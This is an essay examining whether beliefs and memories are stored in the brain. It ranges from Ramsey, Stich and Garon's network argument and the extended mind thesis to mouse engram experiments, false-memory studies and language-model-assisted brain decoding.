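The dispositional account easily explains the belief about zebras, since being startled is the sort of reaction it counts toward belief. The sum is harder to explain. Ana is disposed to agree that 48 + 27 is 75, but if readiness to agree were enough, she would already believe anything she would accept on hearing it from Ben. Dispositionalists therefore have to separate the dispositions she already has from those she would acquire on being asked, a distinction the storage theorist also found hard to draw. Dennett's interpreter can easily credit Ana with the belief about zebras, but doing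 so helps predict almost nothing about her, and there is no particular number of such beliefs to credit her with.

The difficulty may lie in the everyday word "believe", which people rarely need to apply to such cases. The zebra example does show that no one could count all of Ana's beliefs, even in principle. But her belief about the bridge, which she acquired one evening and used the next morning, may still be a stored item.

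### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, challenged even that. They argued that our everyday understanding of one another assumes that beliefs are separate states, each with a content and each able to cause other beliefs and actions. They called this combination propositional modularity. For instance, people find it intelligible that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

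Their best evidence is that we treat beliefs as separate causes. Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying. If Clouseau draws that conclusion, we assume it makes sense to ask whether he based it on the hotel, the train or both, since he could have used one belief without the other.

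Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network in which such questions seem to have no answer. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They coded 16 statements as strings of ones and zeros, using eight digits for the subject ("dogs", "cats" or "fish") and eight for the rest ("have fur", "have gills"). Ten statements were true and six were false. A standard learning procedure adjusted the connection weights and each unit's bias until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

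The trained network, Network A, had stored something, because it classified all 16 statements correctly. It also correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither statement was in its training set. But it has only 68 connections, many of which contribute to every answer, and no weight or unit stands for "dogs have fur" alone. So when the network classifies "dogs have fur" as true, one can't ask whether its information about cats was active or idle, as one can with Clouseau's belief about the train.

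Ramsey and colleagues next trained Network B on the same statements plus one more, "fish have eggs". In a system of stored sentences, the addition would be easy to find. But Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of these differences was the new belief. Both networks could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, but the researchers found no feature that all such networks share, described in terms of weights and units, that could be used in a law of psychology.

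They conclude that if human memory works like this, and the network describes the psychology itself rather than the wiring underneath it, then propositional attitudes do not exist, a view called eliminativism. Science has dropped things before, such as caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat. They acknowledged that their networks were toy models and that it was too early to tell whether human memory works this way. One obvious difference from the networks is that Henry can be told a single new fact without being retrained on all the old ones.

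One reply is that separate beliefs may be patterns in the network's activity rather than in its weights. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each statement produces its own set of four values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a pattern lasts only while the network is handling the statement, and that the network can have only one pattern at a time. People can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while also believing many other things, so the pattern is at best a candidate for an occurrent thought, one that someone is having at the moment.

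The standing belief might then be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. That disposition does last, but Ramsey and colleagues replied that such dispositions can't be separated from one another. The same weights underlie all of them, so again we can't say that the disposition about the train was active while the one about the hotel was not.

Critics also suggested that separate beliefs might be hidden in the weights. A much smaller network shows how this could happen. Suppose it has two weights, a and b, and judges a statement with the code (x, y) by computing ax + by, where a result of 1 means true and 0 means false. "The bridge is closed" has the code (1, 1), and "the ferry is running" has the code (1, −1). If the bridge is closed and the ferry isn't running, a + b must be 1 and a − b must be 0 for the network to judge both statements correctly, so both weights are 0.5. When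 the ferry starts running, a − b must be 1 as well, so a becomes 1 and b becomes 0. Both weights have changed although only one fact has, and neither weight stands for either fact. But the judgement about the bridge depends only on the sum of the weights, and the judgement about the ferry only on their difference, so an engineer who knew this could change either judgement without changing the other.

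Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find one. I chose codes for the two-weight network that make the separation easy. Separation isn't guaranteed in Network A, whose codes overlap and whose hidden units combine them in more complicated ways. So a change in every weight doesn't establish that the beliefs are inseparable, and someone has to look for the right combinations of weights to find out.

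Even if nobody finds stored items that match our beliefs, beliefs may still exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they described were real. The philosopher William Lycan thought that "belief" might likewise turn out to name an inner state with only a few of the properties that common sense gives it. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* defends a minimal reading of everyday psychology that is compatible with almost any discovery about the brain's machinery. This reading seems right for much of what we say about one another, but not for the Clouseau case. Anyone who insists that Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train and not from his belief about the hotel is making a claim about how he reached his conclusion. If his mind worked like Network A, there would be nothing for that claim to describe.

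### Keeping an ability and storing an item

People also speak of memories as stored, and critics of this idea include followers of Wittgenstein as well as people who build neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* distinguishes remembering how to do something, remembering that something is so, and remembering an event one experienced. Ana remembers how to row, remembers that the bridge is closed, and remembers standing at the barrier. She may forget standing at the barrier and still remember that the bridge is closed.

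Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, analysed remembering *that* something is so as knowing it now because one knew it before. Nothing in this mentions storage. In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker built a similar view into a long attack on the language of brain science. Their case against stored memories runs roughly as follows:

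1. To remember that the bridge is closed is to have learned it and still to know it.
2. To know it is to be able to do various things, such as answer Ben's question, correct someone who says it is open, or plan accordingly.
3. People keep or lose abilities, but they don't store them.

So what Ana has kept overnight is not a stored item. She also keeps her ability to row, and nobody would look for the place where it is stored. Similarly, a knife keeps its sharpness without having it stored inside.

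The argument is a good objection to saying that Ana's memory is simply an item in her brain, but it doesn't show that she could keep the ability without such an item. A library keeps its ability to lend *Emma* by having a copy on the shelf, although the ability isn't on the shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry similarly says there is nothing mysterious in the idea that lasting physical processes underlie an ability to remember. It adds that memories need not be stored as separate items in separate places. Robert Hooke pictured storage that way in 1682, with ideas as small bodies laid out along coils in the brain.

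Bennett and Hacker also charge neuroscientists with crediting brains with what only people and other animals do. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On their view, Ana remembers the closure, and it makes no sense to say that her brain or a region of it remembers, just as a ferry crosses the river and its engine does not. *Explaining How the Mind Works* (Trigg and Kalish, 2011) quotes their remark that "it is I who think, not my brain," and extends the charge to cognitive science. Trigg and Kalish accept that brain processes, including what scientists call information processing, are causally necessary for thinking and remembering, but deny that these processes explain what thinking and remembering are.

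Dennett replied that he had himself distinguished what people do from what their parts do as early as 1969. But he argued that research has shown that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and remembering, and that scientists are entitled to stretch the ordinary words to cover them. A part can have a reduced version of what the whole person has, as in his account of stupider and stupider homunculi. This seems a reasonable defence of how neuroscientists talk, since they rarely mean that cells remember in the way a person does. But if "remembers" has a reduced sense when applied to cells, then showing that a brain region or a phone remembers in that sense doesn't show that it remembers as Ana does.

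The American philosopher John Searle accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing our grounds for ascribing a mental state with the state itself. We learn to say that people are in pain by watching how they behave, but the pain can still be a process in the brain. This objection is strong for pains and for the thought that struck Ana at six o'clock, but weaker for her belief at three in the morning, when there may be no conscious process to locate. Searle held that unconscious beliefs are features of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts. On that view, something does persist in Ana's brain overnight, though it isn't yet a thought.

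### Why remembering seems to need a trace

In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that the ordinary concept of remembering requires something to persist. Suppose Ana got lost in a shopping centre at age four, forgot it completely, and later heard the story from her parents. She can now describe the event correctly, and perhaps picture it, but she doesn't remember it. Conversely, someone may think she is inventing a melody or a scene for a painting when she is remembering one.

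Martin and Deutscher said that remembering differs from imagining in its causes, not in how the experience feels or whether the description is accurate. The past experience must produce some state in the person, and that state must later help to produce the recollection. The state must also be a "structural analogue" of what she remembers, though not a perfect one. The groove of a gramophone record, for example, contains no sound, but its shape varies as the sound did. According to Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, this theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory over the following decades.

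Inferring a lasting trace from a past cause relies on the physical assumption that an event can't act directly across a gap in time. Bertrand Russell considered the alternative, which he called mnemic causation, where yesterday's experience causes today's recollection with nothing in between. The philosopher Sven Bernecker defends this idea against the common objection that direct action across time is impossible, but he rejects it on other grounds and concludes that an analysis of memory needs traces. Malcolm denied that there was any gap to bridge. But denying the gap doesn't explain why a blow to the head on Tuesday night should wipe out what Ana learned that evening.

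Critics have also asked who reads the trace. If a little reader in the brain picks the right trace, it must already know what Ana is trying to remember, and the theory hasn't explained how she remembers it. If there is no reader, nothing checks the trace against the past, and Ana might be cut off from the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry recommends accepting that there is no reader. A cue such as Ben's question can set off the trace mechanically, just as a computer carries out a command without anyone interpreting it. Nothing guarantees that the resulting memory is accurate, but that is true of people's memories anyway.

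A harder problem is that many experiences can shape a single trace. If Ana has stood at that barrier in several winters, whatever persists in her brain may be a blend of them all, and it is unclear how that blend could connect her recollection to last night in particular. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan reports that critics think this is incompatible with the kind of trace Martin and Deutscher needed, and he defends their theory. The problem resembles the one about Network A, and it casts more doubt on the claim that traces are separate than on the claim that they exist. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett wrote in 1932 that traces "live with our interests and with them they change".

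The trace is also distinct from the memory. In *Remembering with and without Memory*, the psychologist Klein (2017) objects that the textbook definition of memory, as the encoding, storage and retrieval of information, fits nearly every mental state, since plans, hopes and stereotypes also draw on stored information. He reserves the word for experiences that present an event as part of one's own past, so knowing his dog's name doesn't count. Most psychologists use the word more widely and would ordinarily count Ana's knowledge of the closure. But Klein is right that storage alone doesn't distinguish remembering from many other mental activities.

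### "The Empty Brain" and memory kept in time

The best-known popular attack on the idea that memories are stored is Robert Epstein's *The empty brain*, which the online magazine Aeon published in May 2016. Epstein, an American psychologist, claims that brains contain no memories, representations or copies of anything, and that they don't process information. In his main demonstration, he asked an intern to draw a dollar bill in as much detail as she could, and then to draw it again with a real bill in front of her. The first drawing was far worse, although she had seen dollar bills thousands of times. Epstein concludes that her brain contained no representation of the bill.

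The drawing is good evidence against a photographic copy that she could consult at will, but not against a sketchy representation, which would produce a sketchy drawing. Epstein himself says that someone who had never seen a dollar bill would have done much worse, because seeing them had changed the intern's brain "in a way that allowed her to visualise a dollar bill". Defenders of traces would call that change a trace. He likewise concedes that we can recite songs and poems because the brain has changed "in an orderly way". But when a computer saves a poem, it too undergoes an orderly physical change that lets it display the poem later. To show that the brain doesn't store poems, Epstein would need to show that its change differs from the computer's in some way that matters, for example because it has no parts that correspond to parts of the poem, and his essay doesn't do this.

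Epstein also argues that two people at the same concert will almost certainly be changed in different ways. That is plausible, and it would make it hard to read a memory from one person's brain by matching it with another's. But different physical changes can still store the same information. Networks A and B both stored the fact that dogs have fur, using different weights, and two computers can store the same poem in different formats.

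Epstein thinks scientists went wrong by reasoning that, because computers can behave intelligently and computers process information, anything that behaves intelligently must process information. This inference is invalid, but neither Fodor nor Piccinini argued that way. Epstein's example of catching a fly ball is stronger. A fielder doesn't need to calculate the ball's path from an inner model. According to research he cites from 1995, it is enough to keep moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relation to the surroundings. But that method works because the ball is in view, and Ana can't see the barrier from her kitchen.

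Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) replied to Epstein two months later and listed brains, genomes and immune systems among the things that seem to process information. The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* argues similarly that neural systems transmit signals and turn inputs into outputs, much as computers do. Epstein had in mind information encoded in symbols, such as words, formulas and images, while both articles use the term more broadly. Nearly everyone agrees that the brain processes information in the broader sense, but this doesn't show that it stores sentences. Both sides can therefore be right about the kind of information they mainly have in mind, although Epstein goes too far in flatly denying that the brain processes information.

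In *Memory is not stored in the brain* (2025), the philosopher Victoria Trumbull argues that neuroscientists can only correlate brain activity with people's reports of remembering, and that this doesn't prove storage. Footprints, she says, are correlated with walking, but walking isn't stored in them, and a sonata isn't stored in the piano. She is right that correlation alone is not enough, but footprints are traces. A tracker can learn from them where someone went, how fast, and whether they limped, because the walk left a lasting change whose structure reflects it. Storage theorists claim that Ana's evening left a trace of this kind in her brain, not that the evening itself is there.

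Trumbull also asks how the brain could translate an experience, which is intangible and invisible, into a physical record. That question is hard if it means explaining why remembering feels like anything. But a record needn't resemble what it records, just as Ana's note doesn't look like a bridge. Mind Matters' *Why Memories Cannot Really Be “Stored” Anywhere* (2026), which endorses Trumbull's view, adds that memories don't take up room in the brain as boxes do in an attic. A letter's content doesn't take up room in an envelope either, but the paper it is written on does.

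In the comments under Trumbull's essay, a reader named Kevin Rigley objected that damage to the brain changes what people can recall. This proves, as he says, that memory depends on the brain, but Trumbull can agree with that. According to HowTheLightGetsIn's *Memories are not stored in the brain*, which advertises one of her talks, she holds that the brain enables memory without containing it. Damage to a piano can likewise prevent it from playing a sonata, even though the sonata isn't stored in the piano. To determine whether the brain stores memories or only enables them, researchers need to find lasting changes in the brain that were produced by a particular experience and affect recall of that experience more than recall of others.

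Her own proposal is that time itself stores memory, an idea with roots in the French philosopher Henri Bergson. *Is Experience Stored in the Brain?* also draws on Bergson, and attributes the search for storage to a mistaken view of space, time and perception. The proposal has difficulty explaining why some people recall distant events in great detail and others only vaguely, a question that another reader, Hanna Hoffman, put to Trumbull. Ana and the ferryman may both have stood at the barrier that evening, which is equally past for both of them. If only Ana remembers it, the difference must lie in them, and a difference that lasts from day to day looks very much like a trace.

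### Otto's notebook

Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who remember as we do, but only while they carry metal boxes given to them at birth. If a memory trace could be in a box, perhaps it could also be on paper. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a written record can be part of what someone believes. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He also hears of the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what Inga's memory does for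 her.

They did not mean that every written record is a belief. Otto always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can find the information easily and trusts it as soon as he sees it. He wrote it down because he had already accepted it. Ana's kitchen note fails most of these tests. It stays on the table when she goes out, and she doesn't need it because she remembers what it says.

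A natural objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers replied that this explanation adds an unnecessary step. Nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he thinks about it no more than Inga thinks about her memory.

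This reply deals with how looking things up feels to Otto, but another difference remains. If Inga learns that 53rd Street is flooded, she may realise at once that she can't easily reach the museum. If Otto writes "53rd Street is flooded" on one page and has the museum's address on another, he can't connect the two until he has read both. If a belief has to be available to combine with other beliefs, his entry is a poor one. But people often fail to connect things they know, so the difference between Inga and Otto is one of degree. Other critics, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that the ink means something only because of the conventions of written English, whereas a real mental state must have meaning of its own. Whether that requirement is fair depends on how anything in the brain gets its meaning.

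The notebook is a problem for anyone who holds that believing is just having a stored sentence in the right role. Otto's entry is a stored sentence and largely plays that role, so to deny that the entry is a belief, they must add a condition about where the sentence is, how it connects with others or where its meaning comes from. A dispositionalist can say that Otto is disposed to go to 53rd Street as long as he has his notebook, much as Ana is disposed to read the road signs as long as she has her glasses. Dennett's interpreter will predict Otto correctly either way. On all of these accounts, the belief, if there is one, is Otto's and not the notebook's.

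The navigation program could stand in the same relation to Ben. If he never drove without it and always followed its directions, its record of the closure might count as one of his beliefs. But the record fails the last of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because Ben never accepted that the bridge was closed. The roads office entered the closure while he was having breakfast. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this condition, because people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Without it, though, Ben would believe everything on his phone's map, including which streets are one-way in towns he has never heard of.

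## What experiments on memory traces and brain decoding show

If Ana's brain stores her memory of the barrier, her evening there must have left a trace in her brain. Neuroscientists use mice to test whether a particular memory depends on a particular trace, because the tests involve altering genes and shining light into the brain.

### Switching a memory on

Most of these experiments rely on fear. A mouse that has received electric shocks in a box usually freezes when it returns there, and researchers measure its memory by how long it stays frozen. To find the cells involved, they use a gene called c-fos, which a neuron switches on after it has been very active. In specially modified mice, a neuron that switches on c-fos also produces a protein that makes it fire under blue light. Doxycycline, a drug given in the food, blocks production of the protein. Researchers withdraw the drug during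 one event to label the cells active at that time, then resume it. Later they can reactivate the labelled cells by shining blue light through an optical fibre.

*Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes an early success by Xu Liu and colleagues, who labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, during fear training. Shining light on those cells was enough to bring back the fear response.

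Perhaps light on such cells simply frightens mice, whatever the cells were doing earlier. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, tested this by labelling the memory of a harmless place:

1. A mouse explored box A, where nothing bad happened, and the cells active there became sensitive to light.
2. The next day it received shocks in a very different box, B, while light reactivated the cells from box A.
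3. Over the following two days, the researchers put it back in box A and also in a new box, C.

The mice froze in box A, where they had never received a shock, but no more than normal in box C. Mice whose labelled cells didn't respond to light showed no such fear of box A, and neither did mice that received the shocks without the light. When the researchers labelled the cells for box C instead, the mice froze in C and not in A. In a fourth box, they froze about 25% of the time while the light was on and at background levels while it was off. Other mice, given a choice between two chambers, avoided the one whose cells had been active during the shocks, so the effect wasn't limited to freezing.

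The groups of cells that boxes A and C activated in the dentate gyrus overlapped by only about 1%. In CA1, another part of the hippocampus, the overlap was about 30%, and the same procedure there produced no false memory. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may depend more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active.

This is much better evidence of storage than a correlation between brain activity and remembering, because the researchers changed what the mice did in a particular place by reactivating cells that an earlier visit there had activated. It is less clear what the mice remembered. A mouse might feel that it remembers shocks in box A, or the box might just make it anxious. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* also leaves open whether artificial reactivation brings back the same content as natural recall. Flashing light at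 all the labelled cells presumably doesn't reproduce the order in which they first fired.

### Memories that a mouse cannot reach

Neuroscientists have often explained lasting memories by the strengthening of synapses, the connections between neurons. This strengthening requires new proteins. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, separated it from the memory. They gave mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, immediately after fear training. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, the dose prevented the strengthening but still allowed cells to be labelled. The mice later behaved as if they had forgotten the training, but shining light on the labelled cells brought the memory back.

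So something had survived that the mice could no longer use without help. *What is memory?*, a 2016 proposal, suggests that what survived is the pattern of connections between cells, which could last even if the connections are no stronger than before. On that view, strong synapses help an animal retrieve a memory but do not store it.

Some ordinary forgetting seems to work similarly. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, mice remembered an object after a day but not after two weeks. Stimulating the labelled cells helped them recall it, and inhibiting those cells prevented recall. Mice also forget much of their infancy, as people do. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice formed a fear memory at 17 days old, and stimulating the cells labelled then with light brought it back at 63 days. Mice with as many labelled cells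 but no shocks in infancy didn't freeze under the light.

Ryan, in *Where is the engram*, thinks that many people with Alzheimer's disease, strokes or brain injuries may likewise still have the memories they seem to have lost. But anisomycin doesn't damage the brain the way these conditions do. *Progressive remote memory decline coincides with parvalbumin interneuron hyperexcitability and enhanced inhibition*, a 2025 study of mice bred to develop a form of Alzheimer's, also suggests that reactivating a trace isn't always enough for recall. At 20 weeks old, these mice had trouble recalling an old fear memory, even though their labelled cells in the prefrontal cortex were reactivated about as often as those of healthy mice. Other neurons were inhibiting the labelled cells more strongly than in healthy mice.

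In 2026, *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* complicated this picture. Researchers labelled cells during a memory test, either while the mice were freezing or while they weren't. Reactivating either group later increased freezing. The researchers concluded that only some of the cells active during learning join the trace, and that those cells can be active during recall even when the mouse isn't showing fear. So a mouse may be remembering the shocks while it walks around.

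*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* points out that the cells in a trace can change over time while the memory remains. A memory therefore isn't identical to one set of cells, but it could still be stored, just as a computer file is still stored after it moves to a new disk. The critique adds that molecular, synaptic and larger-scale theories of storage all have some support, but none explains everything. The trace may also extend beyond neurons. *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory* reports that two teams have begun labelling star-shaped support cells in the same way. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* finds that the main principles in this field come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories. Those memories, such as a mouse's fear of a box, are very different from knowing a fact, as Ana knows that the bridge is closed.

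### Recall as rebuilding

Long before anyone could label the cells in a memory trace, psychologists had reasons to doubt that a trace plays back like a recording. Frederic Bartlett asked people in Cambridge to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it after various delays. Their versions became shorter and more like the stories they already knew. Canoes turned into boats, and the ghosts often lost their role in the plot. Bartlett concluded in 1932 that people rebuild a story from a general impression and a few details.

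In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students the same films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was just over 40 miles per hour with "smashed" and just under 32 with "contacted". In a second experiment, 150 students saw a film of an accident and were asked a week later whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 who had earlier heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had heard no question about speed.

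The experiment doesn't show whether the word "smashed" altered the students' traces or left them unchanged and influenced what the students later inferred. In either case, their answers combined what they had seen with something they heard afterwards. But 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said that there was no glass, and all the students remembered enough of the film to answer questions about it.

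A trace can therefore be real without being a copy, because it doesn't have to supply everything in the recollection. If Ana remembers a red and white barrier, the barrier may come from last night and the colours from other barriers she has seen. In the experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, mice formed a false memory from real traces. They had visited box A and had received shocks, but they had never been shocked in box A.

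This changes what it can mean to say that people store thoughts. When the navigation program retrieves its record of the closure, it normally gets back exactly the digits that the roads office sent. What Ana keeps overnight is better described as something that helps her produce a thought in the morning than as the thought itself.

### Can a memory move to another animal?

If a memory consisted of molecules, it might be possible to take it out of one animal and put it into another. The American psychologist James McConnell claimed to have done this with flatworms. He trained worms to react to a light by following it with an electric shock, then cut them up and fed them to untrained worms. In 1962 he reported that these worms reacted to the light more often than worms that had eaten untrained ones. Other laboratories had trouble repeating his results. Allan Hartry and colleagues re-examined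 the effect in 1964, and their results suggested that the food had made the worms more reactive in general and hadn't passed on anything the eaten worms had learned.

In 2018, David Glanzman's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a better-controlled claim. The researchers gave sea slugs a series of electric shocks to the tail. When touched later, these slugs pulled in their siphons, the tubes through which they expel water, for about 50 seconds, compared with about one second in slugs that had received no shocks. The researchers then extracted RNA, a molecule that cells make from their genes, from the nervous systems of the shocked slugs and injected it into seven slugs that had never been shocked. These slugs pulled in their siphons for about 40 seconds when touched. RNA from unshocked slugs didn't have this effect.

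If the result holds up, it suggests that experience leaves lasting changes inside cells as well as at synapses. But the recipient slug gained only a heightened reflex. It withdraws for longer when touched, and nothing in that response represents the shocks or could be true or false about them. If a doctor injected Ben with adrenaline taken from Ana after a fright at a closed bridge, his heart would race, but he wouldn't learn that the bridge was closed. To show that they had transferred a thought, experimenters would need the recipient to respond to something specific that only the donor had learned, such as which of several boxes was dangerous.

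### Reading words and scenes from brain activity

In brain decoding, researchers train a computer to use recordings of brain activity to guess what someone is hearing, seeing or imagining, without moving or reactivating anything in the brain. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues did this with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people each listened to 16 hours of stories so that the researchers could build a separate decoder for each person. When a participant then heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" in a new story, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". By several measures, its output was much closer to the stories than chance would predict.

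The decoder got some exact words right, but more often it captured only the gist. The researchers could tell from its output which of five short stories a participant was imagining, and the decoder produced rough descriptions of silent films. It failed when people silently named animals or told themselves another story while listening, so it depended on what they were paying attention to as well as on the sounds they heard.

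In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) had six people watch and recall short videos in a scanner for about 17 hours each. Other people had written captions for the videos, and a language model converted the captions into long lists of numbers. For each participant, Horikawa trained a simple program to predict these numbers from brain activity. To turn brain activity from a new video into text, a second language model started with a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly replaced or added words. Each round, the method kept the versions whose numbers best matched those predicted from the brain activity.

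The finished descriptions were good enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. When participants closed their eyes and recalled a video, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best of them. These results used brain activity averaged over five repetitions, though Horikawa also got understandable descriptions from single attempts. All six participants were native Japanese speakers, but the descriptions were in English, so they can't have been transcripts of sentences in the participants' heads.

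Decoding inner speech comes closer to producing a transcript. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people with severe speech impairments who had electrodes in the motor cortex, a region that controls movement. In a test with seven words, where chance was 14.3%, a decoding program identified one participant's imagined words 72.6% of the time. Three participants then imagined saying whole sentences that the researchers showed them. The team trained the decoders on up to an hour of this inner speech, together with earlier recordings of the participants trying to speak. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoders got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate was between 26% and 54%.

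The researchers also asked participants to think freely about things such as a favourite film quote. The decoder's output was mostly gibberish with the occasional plausible phrase, and nobody could check whether these phrases matched what the person was thinking. The decoder did better when participants counted coloured shapes, though they weren't told to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during the task, even though the program predicted each number independently of the earlier ones.

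Non-invasive methods that measure electrical or magnetic signals outside the skull are improving too. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded words, including some that hadn't appeared in training, from 723 people who were reading or listening. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) also tested imagined words, using magnetic recordings from 13 trained musicians. Their decoder's first guess was right for 14% of heard words and 7% of imagined ones. A decoder trained on mismatched words and recordings was right about 4% of the time in both cases. The words came from only two poems, each 27 seconds long, and the decoder was given the start and end time of each word.

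### From one brain to another

Maghsoudi and colleagues tested each participant with a decoder trained only on the others, though on the same two poems. Tang's original decoder failed on anyone except the person it was trained on, but later work showed that this limit depended on the method. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, recorded three people while they heard the same stories or watched the same silent films. They used the recordings to learn how to convert each person's brain activity into the corresponding patterns in the other two. With 70 minutes of shared stories, the others' decoders performed 9.2 standard deviations above chance on a new story, compared with 8.3 with 70 minutes of shared films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data reached 15.3.

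So brains differ in how they represent the same story, but at least some of those differences are regular enough to translate from one brain to another. Decoding still requires the person's cooperation, and data from that person remains valuable. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people and found that more data per person helped more than adding people.

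### How much comes from the language model

Many decoders combine evidence from the brain with a language model's expectations about which words are likely. *fMRI2GES* (2025), a method for reconstructing gestures from brain scans, states the usual rule for the step that produces text:

P(text | brain activity) ∝ P(text) × P(brain activity | text)

The first factor on the right comes from the language model and measures how likely the text is before the recording is considered. The second measures how well the text would explain the recording. Suppose Ben, in a scanner, hears that the bridge is closed, and the recording fits "closed" five times better than "open". If the language model gives "open" fifteen times the probability of "closed" in that sentence, the combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "open". The decoder would then produce a fluent sentence that says the opposite of what Ben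 heard. The language model helps the decoder with routine sentences but can mislead it on surprising ones, which carry the most Shannon information.

A decoder's fluent output may not depend on brain data at all. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, connected brain scans to a modern language model and asked the system to choose the next word in a story from 100 candidates. It was right 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. When they replaced all the brain data with zeros, it was still right about 43% of the time. An improved version of Tang's older method, which uses smaller language models and checks each candidate text against the brain activity it should produce, scored about five times higher than this system on reproducing whole stories. However, the two systems decoded different people under different conditions.

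Not every decoder fails this way. When Maghsoudi and colleagues gave their decoder zeros instead of brain data, its accuracy fell to chance. They also found that brain data alone ranked candidate words better than the language model alone for heard speech, but worse for imagined speech. Combining the two worked best in both cases, with more weight on the language model for imagined speech. *Brain-CLIPLM* decodes keywords from electrical recordings, then uses a language model to build sentences around them. It reports that the recordings added information about particular sentences that the language model couldn't supply.

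Horikawa tested whether the brain data influenced word order as well as vocabulary. Shuffling the words of a description made it match the decoded numbers less well, which suggests that those numbers reflected differences such as that between "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird". But the videos mostly showed ordinary scenes, so the method might do much worse with unusual ones, such as a man biting a dog. A decoder trained on scrambled captions also produced scrambled descriptions. Horikawa therefore calls the method an "interpretive interface" and not a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind. This seems right, and it means that the neat, separate sentences in the output are poor evidence that the participants' thoughts took that form.

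### What is decodable and what the brain uses

Even when the information in a decoder's output comes from the brain, the brain may not use it in that form. An observer can estimate how many cars are on a ferry from how low it sits in the water, but the captain may rely on ticket sales and never look at the waterline. A decoder is like the observer. Researchers train it on thousands of examples in which they already know what the person heard or saw, and it picks out whatever differences in the recording go with what was heard or seen. The rest of the brain might respond to the same differences, to others that carry the same information, or to none of those the scanner picks up.

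In one of Kunz and colleagues' experiments, a participant memorised sequences of three arrows, either by silently repeating the directions or by picturing the arrows. The participant recalled the sequences perfectly both ways, but activity in one area of motor cortex distinguished them much better with the verbal strategy. Remembering the arrows can't generally consist in that activity, because the participant remembered them just as well when there was much less of it. The activity may still play a part in remembering them by words.

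Information can also be present in several places at once. Horikawa removed the brain's language areas from the analysis and still identified viewed videos nearly half the time. In Tang's study, a decoder using any one of three brain regions beat chance by most measures. Neither finding shows which regions the person relied on. In a comment published with *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, a reviewer raises a similar worry about decoders that work for both pictures and captions. These decoders might detect an abstract meaning common to both, or they might detect people imagining a scene while reading its caption or silently describing a picture while looking at it.

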